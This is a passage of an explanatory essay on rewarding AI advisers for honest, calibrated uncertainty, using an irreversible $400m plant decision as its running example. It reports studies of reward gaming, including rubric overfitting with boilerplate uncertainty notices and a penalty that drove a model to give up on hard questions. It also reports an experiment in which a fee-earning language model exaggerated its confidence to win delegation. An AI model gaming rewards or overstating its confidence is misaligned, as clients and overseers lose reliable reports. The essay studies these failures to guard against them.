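With the doubled penalty, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions, where giving up is most advantageous. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another.

Their analysis gives three conditions for a reward that a model cannot game in this way. As stated confidence rises, the reward must increase for a right answer and decrease for a wrong one. The average reward must be highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The average reward for stating that chance honestly must also rise with the chance itself, so that the model always gains by finding a better answer. Meeting these conditions removes the incentive to fail, but training can still go badly. Training with one reward that meets all three cut accuracy on easy problems in a mathematics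 set from 53% to 33%.

Some of the rewards that meet the conditions punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the opposite. In most of the experiments, models leaned towards the error that their reward punished less. Training an adviser on irreversible decisions to lean towards underconfidence can also lose money. If the evidence supports a 90% chance of strong demand and the adviser reports 70%, the managers will run the pilot instead of building, and give up $46m in expected value.

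All of this work assumes that someone can mark an answer right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open what a model should do when the evidence does not answer a question. The model could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or offer a guess with almost no confidence. Under deep uncertainty, the first reply is more useful, because the adviser can be certain that the two lists of launches do not show how likely strong demand is.

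### Several answers at once

A right-or-wrong reward also trains a model to keep giving its most probable answer, so repeating a question produces the same answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the right answers and subtracts the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. Where only one answer can be right, a further rule keeps the three confidences from adding up to more than 100%.

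On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, a model trained to give several answers found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per case. A model trained to give a single answer and its confidence found 0.65 when asked three times, and produced more than twice as much text. But the multi-answer model's first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming tasks, its first answer was right more often, 48% of the time compared with 27%. Training an adviser to name more possible outcomes may therefore make its leading recommendation worse, depending on the task.

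In one of their examples, for a patient with a fever who was coughing blood, the model gave tuberculosis a probability of 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for any other disease. An adviser that divided 100% among three possible futures would likewise rule out all others. The method also gives each answer a single probability, so it can express risk but not deep uncertainty. It can't report, for example, that the probability of tuberculosis might be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

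### Late results and lucky gambles

The calibration reward worked because Damani and colleagues had 20,000 questions with known answers. The firm will have only one plant, and nobody will know how well its products sell for several years. By then the developer will have replaced the model that gave the advice. Even if the developer kept the result for training, it would be a single result, and if the market turned out to be strong, the highest reward would go to whichever adviser had put the chance of that at 100%.

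Rewarding profit instead of forecasts creates a different problem, because it can reinforce a bad gamble that happened to succeed. If demand proves strong and no rival appears, building now earns $500m and waiting earns $454.5m, so a reward based on results teaches the model to build. Yet at even odds, waiting was the better decision, with an expected value of $227m against $125m for building.

Pooling results from more plants reduces the problem. If each plant had independent even odds of meeting strong demand, building would look like the better choice only if more than about 85% of them did. The chance of this misleading result is 50% with one plant, 12.5% with three, and about 1% with ten. But ten plants that depend on the same boom provide little more evidence than one. Published case studies can make the problem worse because companies prefer to describe plants that succeeded. A model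 that learned only from those would conclude that building at once is always right.

### Why a range is hard to score

An adviser may honestly be able to say only that the probability of strong demand is between 0.3 and 0.9. No ordinary scoring rule handles such a range, and averaging the Brier scores of its two ends would reward false precision. Lower Brier scores are better. If demand is strong, the ends score 0.49 and 0.01, for an average of 0.25. If demand is weak, they score 0.09 and 0.81, for an average of 0.45. An adviser that reported exactly 0.6 would do better in both cases, scoring 0.16 if demand is strong and 0.36 if it is weak.

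Counting only the better end has the opposite effect. The range from 0.3 to 0.9 would score 0.01 or 0.09, depending on the outcome. A range from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score of zero either way, so every adviser would learn to always report 0 to 1.

The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no cleverer formula can solve this. No scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can meet all of these conditions:

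- The score is a single number.
- It depends only on the forecast and on what happens.
- A tiny change in the forecast never makes the score jump.
- An honest forecast is never worse than some other forecast whatever happens.
- Forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, and every other report does worse, whether those beliefs are a range or one exact probability.

The reason is easiest to see for one event, such as whether demand will be strong. Each possible report has two penalties, one if demand is strong and one if it is weak. Plotting these pairs for every exact probability from 0 to 1 gives a continuous curve. If the pair for a range falls on the lower-penalty side of that curve, a forecaster with some exact belief expects a lower penalty from reporting the range than from reporting that belief. Otherwise, some exact forecast does at least as well as the range whether demand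 is strong or weak, so no forecaster has a reason to report the range.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the theorem slightly and use it against the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce argued that beliefs about an untested coin should span a range, and also holds that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that these two views are incompatible, because no suitable measure of closeness exists for ranges. The philosopher Jason Konek replies that exact and imprecise beliefs may need different kinds of score. Konek's own rules include a setting for how much weight the best and worst cases receive, so someone has to choose an attitude to uncertainty before the scoring starts.

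### Bringing the client into the score

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) let the client choose how to turn a range into a decision. They first confirm the negative result that if the client tells the forecaster nothing, any scoring rule that never punishes honesty must give every forecast the same score. In their scheme, the client announces its choice to the forecaster, who receives a share of what the client earns.

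Announcing a fixed decision rule is not enough to make the adviser report its full range of uncertainty. Suppose the managers are choosing between building now and running the pilot, and announce that they will pick the option whose lowest value is higher. They will run the pilot whether the adviser reports "0.3 to 0.9" or just "0.3". The adviser earns the same either way, so it has no reason to mention the sales department's list.

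Singh and colleagues therefore add a random draw. The managers reveal only that, after receiving the report, they will pick a random point between its two ends and act on that probability. If the point falls nine tenths of the way up, a report of 0.3 to 0.9 gives 0.84 and they build, whereas if the adviser reports only 0.3, they run the pilot, so the upper end now affects the adviser's pay. Singh and colleagues prove that, under a suitable version of this rule, reporting the true range is better for the adviser than any other report. This is consistent with the theorem because the score now depends on a random draw as well as on the forecast and the outcome.

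The scheme would be awkward to use for the plant. No board will let a random draw decide how to spend $400m, although a developer could do so in a simulation. With only two options, different ranges can also lead to the same choices. For example, a range from 50% to 83% would produce the same action as one from 30% to 90% in almost every draw. The adviser's pay would still depend on how the plant turns out, so it would still come late and be affected by luck. Singh and colleagues leave the use of their rule in machine learning to future work.

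*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, proposes another way to elicit a set of probabilities. It keeps an ordinary proper scoring rule but asks the forecaster to list every forecast it would consider acceptable under that rule. If "acceptable" means best according to at least one probability in the set, the list reproduces the set exactly. But the rule scores a single forecast, so it gives a model in training no incentive to make the list complete.

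Their analysis also shows that a cautious forecaster allowed to submit only one number will report 0.5 whenever 0.5 lies inside its range, if it wants the best guaranteed score under the Brier rule. This is because 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters with ranges of 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.95 would both report 0.5. Under a different proper rule, both would report about 0.58. A manager who saw either figure could easily mistake this defensive choice for an estimate of demand.

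### What developers can reward instead

Developers can train on questions that can be answered early. For the plant, these might be whether early customers reorder within six months or whether the rival applies for a building permit by June. The calibration reward applies directly to these questions, but skill on them may not carry over to the long-term decision. In the main experiment by Damani and colleagues, the calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. The developer or the client should choose the questions, because a model that chose its own could increase its reward by picking easy ones. An honest answer with a 95% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

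Simulated decisions can remove luck from training, as they can from testing, if the designer rewards a choice's expected value rather than its result in that run. A simulation can also avoid the problem shown by the theorem about ranges, because the theorem applies only to scores based on what happens. A designer who wrote the two lists of launches knows that they imply 30% and 90%, and can compare the model's range with those figures directly. The weakness is that the model learns the designer's opinion of which launches are comparable, which is the question in dispute in a real firm.

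A third substitute is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for marking an answer. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose results nobody can check. Some rubrics cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, to catch models that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Under such a rubric, a reckless recommendation can get low marks even if the plant later succeeds.

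A rubric for the plant could award a point for each of these:

- The memo names a future in which the rival enters.
- It gives a range for strong demand and a source for each end.
- It states what each option would make impossible, and when.
- It names an event that should reopen the decision.

A model may learn to include the expected statements about uncertainty without judging whether they fit the decision. It could put an irreversibility notice under every option, even an easily reversed one such as the choice of a packaging supplier, and add a vague signpost such as "a major change in market conditions". A lenient judge would give it full marks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats this kind of gaming as overfitting, in which the model adapts to the exact wording of one list of criteria instead of the quality the list is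 meant to capture. If this is right, varying the criteria during training should help.

Rewarding the link between the notice and the advice should help more. The developer can train on matched cases like those in the combined test, such as the plant with and without resale at cost, and give credit only if both the notice and the recommendation change. A program can check that the notice gives the loss as $250m in one version and zero in the other. A model that has learned only to add the heading will fail at least one of these checks. The model could still learn to react to the word "resale", so the developer needs many cases with different reasons why a decision can or cannot be undone.

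Developers can use general written principles in training in a similar way. In constitutional AI, which Shan and Shao include in their survey, an AI gives feedback on a model's answers using a fixed set of principles, and the model is trained on that feedback. A principle such as "never state more confidence than the evidence supports" applies to every subject, but the judge also needs information about what the evidence supports in each case. For the plant, it would need the two lists of launches and the break-even points. Without them, it could reward careful-sounding prose and fail to detect that a range leaves out one department's figure.

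### When confidence wins the job

Better calibration does not help if a model knows its chances and has a reason to misstate them. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this in *The Confidence Game*, where a user can either do a task herself or pay an agent less than her own effort would cost to attempt it. Suppose success is worth $10, doing the task herself costs her $5 in effort, and the agent charges $2. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows whether its chance is high or low and tells her one or the other. It collects the fee even if it fails.

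In the two-round model, agents cannot all remain honest. If they were all honest, the user would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so some agents would exaggerate because it wouldn't damage their reputations. The user also sees how well an agent performs only when she delegates to it, so an agent can sometimes gain by understating its confidence so that she turns it down and doesn't see its weaknesses. But understatement can benefit the agent only if she believes that most agents are dishonest.

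Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Ignorance cannot explain the exaggeration, because the model had been given the correct figure. It exaggerated less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

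The pattern continued on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances:

| | Asked directly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average confidence and accuracy | 10 points | 19 points |
| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

A user who took the reports at face value would have lost 68% of her potential gain from delegating because of the exaggeration in the first experiment. Of that loss, 71% arose because the exaggeration removed information from the reports. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated could not have recovered that part, because the agent gave the same confident report for both good and bad prospects.

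The experiments used one language model, and a program that followed the rules of probability played the user. The set-up gave the model a fee to earn, so the results show what it does when it has such an incentive. They don't show that ordinary training creates one. But Arghal and colleagues point out that the incentive could arise unintentionally. A developer that rewarded advisers for how often clients accepted their recommendations, or came back for more, would be rewarding delegation regardless of the result.

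An AI adviser can gain from sounding sure if managers use its confidence to decide whether to consult it again. The firm can weaken this incentive by asking for the estimate separately from the memo. One copy of the model would receive only the evidence on past launches and give a range, without being told who will use the figure or what depends on it. Another copy would write the memo, and the managers could compare its stated confidence with the first copy's range.
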